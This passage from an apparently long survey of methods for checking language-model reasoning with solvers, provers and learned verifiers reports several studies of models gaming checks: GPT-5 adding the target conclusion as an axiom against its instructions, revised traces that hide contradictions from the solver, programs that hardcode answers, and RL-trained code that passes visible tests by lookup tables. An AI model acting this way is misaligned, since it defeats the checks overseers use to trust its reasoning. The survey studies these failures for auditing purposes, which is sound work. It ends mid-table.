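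People often leave premises out, so a checker that supplied none would be of little use. VeriCoT lists the premises it supplies, so a reader can object to them. But within the system, a language model assesses them. It found that the source supported between 87% and 96% of the premises attributed to it, depending on the test set. It accepted between 84% and 93% of the common-sense premises, with the lowest rate on SARA. If a tax-law trace needed three common-sense premises and each had an independent 84% chance of being acceptable, all three would be acceptable only 59% of the time.

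In one of Feng and colleagues' tax examples, the question is whether section 3306(c)(1) of the tax code applies to Alice's employment of Bob, whom she paid $3,200 for farm work. The document supplied with the question says only that the section "applies to agricultural labor". VeriCoT adds the premise that the section covers anyone who performs agricultural labour, and labels it common sense. The conclusion follows immediately from that premise, but whether the section really covers everyone who does such work is a legal question that the solver does not answer.

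### LogicTrack: checking while the model writes

VeriCoT waits until a trace is complete, by which time an early mistake may have spoiled everything after it. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, check each step as the model writes it. The model has to state the facts it is using, any background assumptions, and its conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates all of this, and Z3 tests whether the conclusion follows. The step then receives a score:

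$$\text{score} = \lambda F + (1-\lambda)V$$

*F* is 1 if the facts come from the problem, the assumptions are acceptable and none of them conflict. Otherwise it is 0. *V* is 1 if the conclusion follows, and 0 if the solver refutes it or the translation never runs. If the solver leaves the step undecided, *V* is α, a number between 0 and 1. The weight λ sets how much *F* counts. Hu and colleagues don't give values for λ or α.

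The model may continue if the step scores at least 0.8 and the average score so far is at least 0.5. Otherwise LogicTrack sends the model feedback on what went wrong, and the model rewrites the step. After two unsuccessful rewrites, LogicTrack keeps the version with the highest score, so a finished trace may still contain failed steps. For example, if λ and α were both ½ and the premises were good, a fully valid step would score 1 and an undecided step would score 0.75. The undecided step would go back for rewriting but could still end up in the trace.

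Hu and colleagues justify the partial credit on the grounds that a step may be too hard for the solver without being wrong. That is reasonable when the solver runs out of time. But their definition also gives partial credit when the solver establishes that the conclusion neither follows from the premises nor contradicts them, as with "Charlie is at most 15". Such a step is invalid, and it's hard to see why it should receive any credit.

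The LogicTrack evaluation used seven models and eight test sets, and compared three measures for each combination: the accuracy of the answers, the share of steps that the solver could not verify, and a score combining the two. LogicTrack did better in 133 of the 168 comparisons. Averaged over models and test sets, the share of unverified steps fell by about 15 percentage points and accuracy rose by about 3. Accuracy fell in 18 of the 56 combinations of model and test set.

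The following cases show how differently the two measures can move:

| Model and test set | Unverified steps, before and after | Correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, ProofWriter | 37.5% → 23.8% | 54.3% → 79.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, LogiQA | 46.3% → 16.1% | 61.9% → 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, LogiQA | 63.1% → 68.6% | 62.5% → 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, SemEval | 63.8% → 74.0% | 93.7% → 93.7% |
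| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, SARA | 55.0% → 68.4% | 77.9% → 77.2% |

LogiQA tests logical reasoning about short passages of text. On it, GPT-4o-mini wrote far more steps that passed than Gemini did and had fewer unverified steps, but it got fewer answers right.

Hu and colleagues also tested each half of the score separately on SARA. With only the judge's half, Llama 3.1 8B answered 64.0% of the questions correctly, up from 52.9%, even though its share of unverified steps rose from 39% to 49%. With only the solver's half, unverified steps fell to 8%, but accuracy was slightly lower than with the judge's half, at 62.5%. So most of the improvement in accuracy doesn't require the solver. The solver mainly increases the share of steps that pass the solver, as expected, since LogicTrack keeps requesting rewrites until they do.

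### What a pass means after a rewrite

Retrying is harmless only if the checker reliably rejects bad steps, because each retry gives a bad step another chance to be accepted. Suppose a checker accepts 5% of bad steps. A model that keeps producing bad versions of a step and has three independent tries will get one accepted about 14% of the time. In practice the tries aren't independent, since the model receives feedback on why the last one failed.

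VeriCoT's figures are consistent with this worry. When a trace failed, Feng and colleagues showed the model the errors and asked for a revision. On ProofWriter, the pass rate rose from 45.2% to 60.1% while precision fell from 94.1% to 90.1%, which implies that only about 78% of the newly accepted traces had correct answers. On SARA, the pass rate rose from 15.2% to 25.2% and precision fell from 87.0% to 85.5%. On BioASQ, however, precision rose from 84.3% to 86.3%. Adding the judge's comments to the feedback made little difference.

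Three of the revisions show what a model may do to pass the check. In a ProofWriter puzzle, the trace said that the mouse eats the tiger and that nothing else eats anything. VeriCoT marked this as ungrounded. It was false, because the puzzle also says that the rabbit eats the dog, but that sentence wasn't in the store yet. The model improved the trace by removing the claim, which it had never needed, and the trace passed.

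A biomedical trace asked whether connexin hemichannels, a type of pore in cell membranes, could deliver drugs. One step said that they admit molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass, and a later step said that they admit large drug molecules. A common-sense premise put these above 1,000 daltons, and the solver correctly reported a contradiction. The revised trace argues from a particular type of pore, Cx43, and it passed. Its printed formulas state that:

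- hemichannels admit only molecules of up to 1,000 daltons
- Cx43 channels are hemichannels
- Cx43 channels admit macromolecules
- macromolecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons

These formulas can all be true only if there are no Cx43 channels or no macromolecules. The first version stated that a large drug molecule passes through a hemichannel, so the solver could find the conflict. The revised formulas don't require any macromolecules to exist, so the solver can satisfy them by assigning none. The biological conflict remains, but the solver no longer detects it in the revised trace.

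In the tax example about Alice and Bob, the trace included the remark "there might be jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT couldn't translate "might", so the trace failed. It passed after the model deleted the remark. The answer didn't depend on the remark, but a lawyer might well have wanted to see it. LogicTrack may discourage such remarks too. Its judge's instructions include "we don't know if cat is round" as an example of an assumption to reject, although they also call for leniency and for flagging only direct conflicts.

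Training a model on a checker's verdicts can reward it for writing steps that translate easily into logic, which may or may not be better steps. Feng and colleagues trained a small model to prefer traces that passed VeriCoT over traces that failed. On BioASQ, its pass rate rose from 22.9% to 26.8%, while its accuracy went from 79.7% to 79.4%. *VeriLogic* (2026) goes further, using reinforcement learning with formally verified feedback on the model's own reasoning.

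### How often translations go wrong

A translator can fail by producing output that the solver can't run, or output that runs but means the wrong thing. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) follows earlier work in counting these separately. Failures to run are easy to spot, but a translation with the wrong meaning can make a valid step fail or an invalid one pass. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives the example of a translator that writes *like* in one formula and *likes* in another. The solver treats them as unrelated, so a valid step appears not to follow. An invented premise can make an invalid step pass.

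Direct measurements of such errors are still scarce. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) describes a system that translates a model's informal arguments about computer programs. A manual review found that 90 of 108 sampled steps (83%) were translated correctly. If errors were independent, a ten-step trace would have a 16% chance of being translated without error. A bad translation only wastes time in that system, because a separate test decides whether the final result is correct, but VeriCoT has no such test.

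*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared 950 translations by language models with reference translations. In 260 cases, the two gave the same verdict but were not logically equivalent, so the solver's verdict could not reveal the mistake. For instance, if a translator turned the benefits rule's "under 21" into "under 25", the solver would still conclude that Charlie qualifies, and the error would go unnoticed until someone aged 22 applied.

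One possible remedy is to translate the formula back into English and see whether it still matches the original. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) proposes such a round trip, using a solver to check whether the formal versions are equivalent. Singh and colleagues tested back-translation on 488 translations, and it scored 0.578 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A language model they trained for the task scored 0.950 on the same translations, but a version of it scored only 0.642 on an unfamiliar set of logic puzzles.

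An auditor should worry most about translators that repair mistakes. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that experts had marked as error-free and had GPT-5.2 make a subtly wrong copy of each. Eight translators then turned both versions into Lean statements, and a prover tried to prove or refute them. If a wrong step becomes a provable statement, the translator has corrected the error without flagging it.

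In one example, a step that starts from 3ˣ = 5 gives 45 in the original and 51 in the altered copy. The translator Kimina correctly made *x* a real number when translating the original, but made it a natural number when translating the altered copy. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so anything follows from that premise, including the wrong result of 51.

All four specialised translators often corrected errors in the steps they translated. On the harder mathematics, Goedel did so most often, though it was also the best at preserving correct steps. That makes sense if its developers trained it to turn mathematics into statements that Lean can prove, where fixing a slip in the input helps. An auditor, however, needs the translation to keep the error. General-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected far fewer errors, so the problem doesn't seem inherent in translation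 by language models. Cornish and colleagues point out that their test still misses some mistakes. For example, a translator that turned every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid step into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

### When the prover can change the premises

Requiring a model to find a proof creates another incentive to get the premises wrong. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems in English, which the models had to translate into Lean and prove. When a model did both in one pass, the study found little sign of cheating. Both models usually reported failure when they couldn't find a proof, even when the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

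Kim and colleagues then split the work into two stages. The model first translated the problem, then received the finished translation with instructions to prove the theorem without changing the axioms. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, usually after failed attempts at a proof. In 59 of the 105 cases they examined, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Lean accepted these proofs because they followed validly from the axioms, including the made-up ones.

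DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms. Its errors usually occurred earlier, in the translation. One problem says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asks whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The problem doesn't state that the last summer games took place in Tokyo, or that medals won there count as medals won at the games. DeepSeek-R1 translated "in Tokyo" as "at the last Olympics", which made the premise identical to the conclusion. Its reasoning trace contains a remark that this reading would make the theorem trivial. GPT-5 translated the same premise correctly, then added the conclusion as an axiom, but its final answer was that the result was uncertain.

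A program can detect GPT-5's additions by comparing the axioms before and after the proof. This comparison can't catch DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation, because the axioms never changed. The language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge also missed that mistranslation and another in a different problem, where DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores.

When a step does not follow, VeriCoT's premise generator is designed to add an assumption to support that step. GPT-5 also did this, although its instructions forbade it. VeriCoT's judge is meant to catch bad assumptions, but Kim and colleagues' cases suggest that a judge may overlook a subtle change of meaning.

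### Who has to be trusted

An auditor can run the same formulas through a different solver, so the solver's check is about as independent as the checkers for the Logic Theorist's proofs. But the translator, the source of the premises and the judge are all language models. In VeriCoT, Claude 3.5 Sonnet both translated the steps and proposed the premises. In LogicTrack, GPT-4o-mini was both translator and judge, whichever model wrote the trace. If it misread a sentence when translating, it could easily make the same mistake when judging. *VeryTrace* (2026) describes a third system, which turns a trace into explicit claims and combines fixed checks with audits by a language model. Here too, an auditor can verify some parts but has to trust others.

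VeriCoT can prove that the translated trace follows from the translated premises, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee that the original trace or the premises are correct.

An auditor who wants to know only whether the answer follows can read just the premises and the last formula, as with a Lean proof. The solver has established that the last formula follows from the premises, even if the formulas in between are mistranslations. To find out whether the steps in the trace are valid, the auditor has to check that every formula matches its sentence. For a trace of 144 sentences, the average in Bogdan and colleagues' sample, that would probably take longer than checking the trace by eye.

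Writing the reasoning in formal code from the start would remove the need to translate individual steps, but someone would still have to translate the problem.

### Steps that resist translation

Some sentences in a trace contain no claim to check. "Let x = 5" introduces a name, and "let me try another approach" states a plan. Cornish and colleagues set aside 2,298 of their 15,082 steps that only declared something. Leaving such sentences out does little harm, and the difficult cases are inferences that ordinary logic represents badly.

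VeriCoT failed on "might" because its formulas can express only definite statements. A translator could write probabilities as numbers, since the solver handles arithmetic, but most traces don't give any. Turning every "probably" into a plain statement isn't safe either, because it hides how uncertainty builds up over a trace. A valid argument preserves truth however long it is, but high probability can fall with each step. If each of seven steps has a 90% chance of being right given the ones before, the chance that all seven are right is about 48%.

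The biomedical source in Feng and colleagues' example describes results suggesting that channels between cells can carry large drug molecules, and calls this evidence that the route could deliver drugs. The formula states that every such channel admits every such molecule, and treats this as the cause of the channel's potential to deliver drugs. A single molecule that didn't fit would refute the formula but hardly affect the evidence.

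Causal claims often depend on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a fuse blew and a lamp went out. If the fuse hadn't blown, the lamp would still be on. If a translator uses the "implies" of the Logic Theorist's formulas, this claim comes out true merely because the fuse did blow, and so does the claim that the lamp would have exploded if the fuse hadn't blown. A more elaborate translation can represent causes better, but it has to include a model of how the lamp works, which someone also has to check.

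**Value judgements.** The trace about drug delivery also called the channels "highly attractive targets". The translator turned this into "has drug delivery potential", the same term used for the much weaker claim about evidence. Even a separate term for "attractive" would not help much. Suppose a trace concludes that a company took reasonable care because it inspected its brakes every month. A solver can check the argument if given the premise that monthly inspections amount to reasonable care, but the parties' whole dispute would be about that premise.

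An inference to the best explanation can be reasonable without being logically valid. A person who sees that every street is wet may reasonably conclude that it has rained, even though burst pipes or a street-cleaning lorry could also have wet the streets. The inference can become unreasonable when new information arrives, for instance that the lorry has just gone past. In ordinary logic, by contrast, adding premises to a valid argument never makes it invalid. The premise that only rain wets streets would make the inference valid, but that premise is false. So VeriCoT would have to either reject a sensible inference as ungrounded or accept it based on a false premise.

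## Reasoning in a formal language whose execution gives the answer

A language model can write its reasoning as a program or a set of formulas, rather than in prose, and have an interpreter or solver compute the answer. The auditor then reads the same lines that the computer runs.

### A timetable in nine lines

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each give one talk, in slots 1 to 3. Ben speaks immediately after Ana, and Cara doesn't speak first. When does Cara speak? A model could write the puzzle in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers:

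```
(declare-const ana Int)
(declare-const ben Int)
(declare-const cara Int)
(assert (and (<= 1 ana 3) (<= 1 ben 3) (<= 1 cara 3)))
(assert (distinct ana ben cara))
(assert (= ben (+ ana 1)))
(assert (not (= cara 1)))
(check-sat)
(get-value (cara))
```

The first three lines introduce a slot number for each speaker, and the next two require the slots to be different numbers from 1 to 3. The two clues follow, with each operator written before its arguments. Z3 searches for numbers that satisfy every constraint and returns 3 for cara.

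That shows only that Cara can speak third. To find out whether she must, the model adds the constraint that cara is not 3 and runs the program again. Z3 reports "unsat", meaning no numbers satisfy all the constraints, so Cara must speak third. Without the clue about Cara, she could also have spoken first, and the second run would have reported "sat".

In a prose trace, a model can argue correctly for slot 3 and then answer 2. Here the answer is computed from the constraints, so getting a different answer requires changing them. *Fact* (2024), which used programs of this kind to train models on images, states that running a program "faithfully leads to its own answer". This is true by construction, but it is also true of a program that only prints 3.

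### Who gives the final answer

The idea dates from 2022 and 2023. Methods such as Program of Thoughts and PAL (Program-Aided Language Models) prompted a model to write Python code, which an interpreter then ran. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) traces today's code-using models back to these methods. Logic-LM and LINC applied the idea to logic in 2023, passing the model's formulas to a solver or theorem prover.

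Developers have since moved from prompting for a single program to training models to mix prose and code. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) lists ReTool, ToRL and SimpleTIR, which use rewards to teach a model when to run code. In the version that *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes, the model writes either prose or code at each turn. A sandbox runs the code, returns the output or an error message, and keeps the variables for later turns. The model then writes the final answer itself.

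The model can then disregard the program's output, so its answer may not follow from the program. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) calls one such failure "Tool Ignored" and includes a prompt for detecting it by checking whether the code had returned the correct result.

On legal questions, however, *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that models reasoning over formulas were more accurate than a solver working from the formulas alone. The solver often reported that a conclusion didn't follow because the formulas lacked a connecting assumption, while the models supplied one without stating it. Developers who want accuracy will therefore be tempted to let the model overrule the solver, but an auditor would want to prevent that.

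### Sequent-Prover

In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve problems by writing complete SMT-LIB programs like the one above. The model has up to ten turns, and at each one it can send a program to Z3 or finish with an answer. Z3 returns a verdict or an error message, and the model can repair the program and try again. As in other recent systems, the model writes the final answer.

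To decide whether a claim follows from the premises, the model should run the same two tests as VeriCoT. The first checks whether the premises and the claim can all be true together, and the second checks the premises with the claim's negation. If both combinations are possible, the premises neither prove nor disprove the claim. If neither is possible, the premises as written contradict each other.

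One puzzle asks whether Tom will rent a flat at the Olive Garden. He will rent only if the deposit is under $1,500, but the deposit there is at least a month's rent, which is $2,000. Before training, a model with 4 billion parameters tested only the claim that Tom won't rent. It found this claim possible and concluded that the question was open. After training, the model also tested the claim that he will rent, found it impossible, and correctly answered "false".

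Another puzzle asks whether an animal called Rockie is a turtle. The premises imply that Rockie is a rabbit or a squirrel, but they don't rule out that a rabbit could also be a turtle. The untrained model added axioms to rule that out and answered "false" instead of "uncertain". The trained model added similar axioms at first. It then found that both the claim and its negation were impossible, tested the premises alone, and found that they now contradicted each other. It removed the axioms and answered "uncertain". The solver helped only because the invented axioms caused a contradiction.

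To produce training examples, a larger model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, attempted about 3,000 problems, usually three times each, without seeing the answers. Ganguly and colleagues graded an attempt "gold" if it ended with the right answer and included a substantial program that mentioned enough of the problem and got a verdict from Z3. They graded right answers with weaker programs "silver" and rejected most of the rest. Of 14,307 attempts, 10,785 were gold and 464 silver. The smaller models first learned to imitate the gold attempts, then trained on pairs to prefer gold attempts over silver or rejected ones.

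A program mentions enough of the problem if at least a quarter of the problem's significant words appear somewhere in it, even in comments. Ganguly and colleagues call this grounding, and call a program that fails the test "decorative". A wrong program can easily pass. If a model swapped Ana and Ben in the timetable, making Ana speak immediately after Ben, every name would still appear. Z3 would still put Cara third, so the attempt could count as gold despite the wrong order. The stated conditions also don't require Z3's verdict to support the answer.

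**Results.** The evaluation used 7,254 problems from 37 test sets, with four attempts at each. The figures below are from before and after both stages of training:

| Parameters | Attempts with the right answer | Problems right on all four attempts | Solver calls that failed with an error | Solver calls returning "unsat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 85.6% → 97.0% | 64.1% → 91.7% | 41.3% → 19.0% | 12.3% → 35.3% |
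| 9 billion | 94.8% → 97.7% | 85.8% → 93.4% | 26.0% → 14.4% | 22.7% → 40.0% |
| 27 billion | 99.1% → 99.5% | 97.7% → 98.6% | 16.9% → 5.5% | 25.0% → 49.1% |

The smallest model improved most, mainly by becoming more consistent. The largest had little room to improve in accuracy, but its programs had fewer errors and returned "unsat" about twice as often. The "unsat" results matter because proving that a claim follows requires one on its negation.

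High accuracy is weaker evidence of solver-based reasoning than it looks. Hard logic puzzles make up only 14.5% of the problems, and the rest include trivia and medical exam questions. Z3 has no medical facts built in, so on the medical questions it can only work with facts the model recalled and wrote into the program.

Ganguly and colleagues also counted how often a right answer came with a substantial, grounded program and a verdict. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model did this in 76.5% of attempts, about nine points below its accuracy. The gap is larger for GPT-OSS-120B, a much bigger open model from OpenAI, which often reached the right answer without a program that passed the tests. It was one point more accurate on average than Sequent-Prover's 9-billion-parameter version, but scored 35 points lower on this stricter measure. Some of the difference may come from naming habits, since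 a program that calls people J and K can score poorly on grounding even if it represents the puzzle well.

Ganguly and colleagues say that a successful solver run doesn't guarantee a faithful translation. They compare the problem to the one human verification engineers face in deciding what to model and what to leave out. Most tasks have no reference translation, and even when one exists, no program can decide in every case whether two first-order formulas are equivalent. Grounding is therefore only a proxy for preserving the meaning.

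### VeryTrace

*VeryTrace* begins with a prose trace and an answer, so running its formal version doesn't produce the answer. A language model rewrites the trace in a format that a program can partly execute. Every step has a type and a list of the facts or earlier steps it relies on. The car park calculation would look roughly like this:

1. ASSUME: the charge is £3 for each hour or part of an hour
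2. COMPUTE: minutes = (11 × 60 + 30) − (9 × 60 + 10), updating minutes to 140
3. DEDUCE: 140 minutes counts as three hours (from steps 1 and 2)
4. COMPUTE: fee = 3 × 3, updating fee to 9
5. CONCLUDE: the driver owes £9

A fixed program checks that no step relies on a later one, redoes the calculations in steps 2 and 4, and tests any constraints the translator could write as code. A language model judges the assumption, the deduction in step 3, any constraints left in words, and whether the conclusion follows. The translator is instructed to use calculations wherever possible, so a better translation would replace step 3 with a formula for rounding up.

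A translator that is given a faulty trace might leave out the rule that the trace breaks. To prevent this, VeryTrace first has a model extract the facts, assumptions and constraints from the question alone. But the printed instructions for the next stage tell the translator to add any assumptions it finds in the trace. If the trace included the assumption that the first 20 minutes were free, the translator would add that too. The judge is supposed to test assumptions against the context of the problem, which may by then include the added assumption.

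In the main test, three different models wrote traces. The table shows results for one of them, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, which also filled every other role. VeryTrace could ask for up to five rounds of corrections:

| Task | Model alone | With VeryTrace | With a model doing the mechanical checks too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 competition mathematics problems | 83.3% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Robot planning, small grids | not given | 98% | 99% |
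| Robot planning, medium grids | not given | 91% | 84% |
| Robot planning, large grids | not given | 82% | 77% |
| Family relationships in stories | 36.0% | 70.0% | 67.9% |

Across all the planning tasks in the main test, the model alone succeeded 60.3% of the time and VeryTrace 89.3%. The table's planning figures and its entire last column come from a separate comparison, in which VeryTrace scored 69.4% on the family stories. Mechanical checks seem to help on longer plans. In mathematics, the difference is only two problems.

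The stories leave little for a program to execute. Code handled 81% of the checks on calculations in the mathematics problems, but under 3% in the stories. A simpler method, in which the model generates and answers its own checking questions, did as well on the stories, at 70.3%. On a set of grade-school mathematics solutions from ProcessBench, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones, so it may miss a mistake even in a trace it can partly execute.

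### From a solver's proof to readable steps

A solver's verdict may be correct without making the reason clear to a reader. Z3 can print a proof, but few people could follow one. In *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?*, Xie and Wang (2026) give the example of a short program that replaces the last item of one list with all the items of another. Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, used Z3 to prove the program correct. The proof has 10,003 lines, and 82% of them are low-level steps, such as a statement that a term equals itself.

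Their system, VCoT-Lift, turns such proofs into steps that a programmer can read. One language model reads the whole Z3 proof and writes corresponding assertions and lemmas in Verus. Other model calls check for important omissions, using only the eight most informative of Z3's 36 kinds of proof rule. A further stage removes trivial steps, and the last repairs errors until Verus accepts the result. For the list program, this produces 82 additional lines in five phases: general facts about lists, the loop that copies the first list, a link between the loops, the loop that adds the second list, and the conclusion.

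Verus accepted the new steps, which shows that they are valid but not that Z3 used them. The claim that the readable version captures the original proof depends on the language models that compared the two. Any valid explanation is enough for someone who only wants to understand why the program is correct, but someone investigating what Z3 did would need the 10,003 lines.

Xie and Wang used the expanded proofs of 150 programs to build VCoT-Bench, a set of 1,988 tasks in which a model has to fill in missing steps. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 71.6% when about 10% of the blocks of steps were missing and 17.2% when all of them were. The scores give partial credit, and another language model judged whether the meaning was right, agreeing with the researchers 92.7% of the time. The tested models date from 2025 and early 2026, so current ones would probably do better. Models were worse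 at restoring steps in the middle of a proof than at either end. Filling a gap in the middle requires tracking what the program has done so far, while openings and endings tend to follow familiar patterns.

### Fitting the program to an answer

The timetable program's answer necessarily follows from its constraints, but the model could have settled on the answer before working out the constraints. It could have chosen slot 3 first and then written a program to produce it, either by setting cara to 3 or by choosing clues that lead to that slot.

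Cruder versions of this are common. In *Once Upon an Input*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) examined programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote under Program of Thoughts prompting. More than half of those for tasks suited to computation simply contained the answer. In one task, the model had to count objects in a picture. Its program set two counts to zero, described the picture in comments, reset the counts to 2 and 1, and added them to get 3. The right answer was 1. All the relevant reasoning was in the comments, which the interpreter ignores.

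Their remedy is to have the model write down the data first and then a program that takes the data as input. A reviewer that combines a language model with an interpreter sends back programs that have the answer written in. On the same kinds of task, this reduced the number of faulty programs by 65%. It also lets an auditor test a program by changing the data and running it again, since a program that only prints 3 will still print 3.

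Training can encourage shortcuts of this kind. In an experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), reinforcement learning rewarded a small model for writing code that passed tests it could see. If the tests require that *f*(2) = 4 and *f*(3) = 9, a table with those two entries will pass but fail on *f*(4). The model often wrote such tables, while its reasoning trace contained only generic remarks about debugging. An auditor would have needed to read the code to find them. In work on images, *CodeV* (2025) reports that models use tools decoratively when training rewards only the final answer, and that also rewarding relevant tool use makes this less common.

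A more direct test for fitted formulas is to ask for opposite answers. Kim and colleagues told GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to prove a conclusion true in some runs and false in others. The models wrote their own axioms each time. With faithful axioms, at most one proof should succeed unless the premises contradict each other. On one set of 203 problems, both proofs succeeded for 7 to 11, depending on the model and the prompt. Most of those problems were faulty, usually because their premises contradicted each other, and excluding them reduced the count to between 0 and 4. So these two models seldom fitted their axioms to whichever answer they were told to prove. The test would miss a model that fitted its axioms only to the answer it already favoured.

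A subtle choice of encoding would be harder to catch. Suppose the puzzle had said only that Ben speaks after Ana, without "immediately". Cara could then speak second or third, but a model that wrote the same nine lines would still get slot 3, and the second run would still find no other slot. If the user had mentioned expecting Cara to speak third, the model might have chosen the stricter reading to match, or it might have misread the clue. The program would be the same either way, so an auditor could see that the constraint is too strong but not why the model wrote it.

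*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) notes that models sometimes settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. Early commitment is harder to interpret with code, because the solution is a program and a model can choose one without knowing its output. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) found that on 164 Python problems, 85–88% of the reasoning text came after the model had committed to a solution. But a programmer can decide to sort a list before knowing which item will come first. Evidence of fitting would have to show that the model had committed to the program's output, such as slot 3, before it wrote the constraints.

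## Judging steps with a learned verifier

Many traces contain steps that nobody can reliably translate into logic or code. The usual alternative is a learned verifier, a language model trained or prompted to read and judge each step. It may score every step or only name the first faulty one. It can consider claims qualified by "probably" and inferences to the best explanation, which a solver handles badly. VeriCoT already uses a model to judge premises, but a learned verifier judges the inferences as well.

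### Process reward models

Modern step verifiers date from an experiment at OpenAI. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label the steps of mathematical solutions written by a version of GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered ambiguous cases, such as a valid but unhelpful step. One solution involves a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, *x*. The solution correctly gets from x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 to 5x = 6x − 14. If it had said 5x = 6x − 7 instead, that line would have earned a negative label. The researchers used labels only up to the first mistake in a solution.

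The labellers produced about 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions. To make good use of their time, Lightman and colleagues chose solutions with wrong final answers that the current version of the verifier rated highly. The verifier must have misjudged at least one step in each.

They then trained GPT-4 to predict the labels. This process reward model gives each step a probability of being correct, and the product of these probabilities is the score for the whole solution. For comparison, they trained an outcome reward model, which learns only from whether final answers are right. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, each model chose one of 100 solutions to each question. The process reward model's choices had the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

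These figures count right answers, so they don't show how often the model judged a step correctly. ProcessBench measures that more directly. *NCV* (2025) describes it as a set of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first error, if any. A verifier must identify that step or report that there is no error. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a verifier that accepts every solution scores zero.

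Human labels are expensive, so researchers have tried to do without them. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a verifier trained on automatically generated labels did very badly on ProcessBench. The best overall result came from a model trained with large-scale step annotation. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) reports that even strong verifiers have difficulty finding the earliest error.

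### Proofs with known errors

Formal proofs provide a cleaner test, because a conventional program can determine whether each one is correct. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, gave 24 models 300 short proofs in propositional logic, half of them faulty. If a model called a proof faulty, it had to quote the first bad line, classify the error and describe it. The four strongest models also took a harder test with 50 long proofs. The table shows how often some of the models got the whole task right, and how often the bare verdict was right:

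| Model | Short proofs, whole task | Short proofs, verdict only | Long proofs, whole task | Long proofs, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 97% | 48% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 94% | 65% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 95% | 64% | 66% |
| o3 | 82% | 92% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 51% | not tested | not tested |

GPT-4o's verdicts were no better than guesses, which became much more obvious when it had to locate the errors.

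The long proofs have 720 to 987 lines. Only 9 of the 50 contain an error, so a verifier that always answered "correct" would score 82%. None of the four models reached that. With so few proofs, each score could be off by about 13 percentage points, and newer models would probably do better. But a conventional checker correctly checks a proof of this length in one pass.

The models also applied the same rule differently from one proof to the next. GPT-5 rejected a step from "not (not-A and C)" to "A or not-C", because the rule gives "not-not-A or not-C" and removing the double negation takes another step. In a different proof, it accepted a step that took the same shortcut. GPT-4.1 rejected a correct proof, but in the space for describing the error it wrote a long discussion that concluded the proof was correct.

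A verifier might miss the same errors as the model that wrote the proof, especially if they are the same model. The evidence is mixed. When o3 judged faulty proofs, it was 33 percentage points more likely to accept its own than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but the sample was small and the difference could be due to chance. Gemini was not more likely to accept its own. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often write proofs containing errors that they reject when given the same inference in isolation. So a model can usefully check its own work, at least if it checks one inference at a time.

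### Small error rates over many steps

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, define a verifier as a function *h* that takes a problem *x* and the first ℓ steps of a trace:

$$h(x, (\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_\ell)) \in \{\text{YES}, \text{NO}\}$$

The verifier *h* should output YES if step ℓ is a valid inference from the problem and the steps before it, assuming the earlier steps are correct. To check a trace, we run *h* on step 1, then on steps 1 and 2, and so on. The trace passes if every output is YES. Otherwise, the first NO marks the faulty step.

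A verifier makes a soundness mistake when it accepts an incorrect step, and a completeness mistake when it rejects a correct one. If a verifier wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept a fully correct trace of 50 steps with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If it wrongly rejects 2%, this probability falls to about 36%.

An auditor of finished traces would have to deal with all those false alarms. When a verifier guides a model as it writes, however, a wrong rejection matters less because the model can just try again. Suppose a model writes a correct next step 80% of the time and keeps trying until the verifier accepts one. If the verifier accepts 99% of correct steps and 5% of incorrect ones, the probability that an accepted step is correct is

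$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.99}{0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.05} \approx 0.9875$$

If the steps are independent, all 50 will be correct with probability 0.9875⁵⁰, or about 53%. Without the verifier, the probability would be 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. Changing the verifier's two error rates gives:

| Correct steps rejected | Incorrect steps accepted | Chance that all 50 steps are correct |
|---|---|---|
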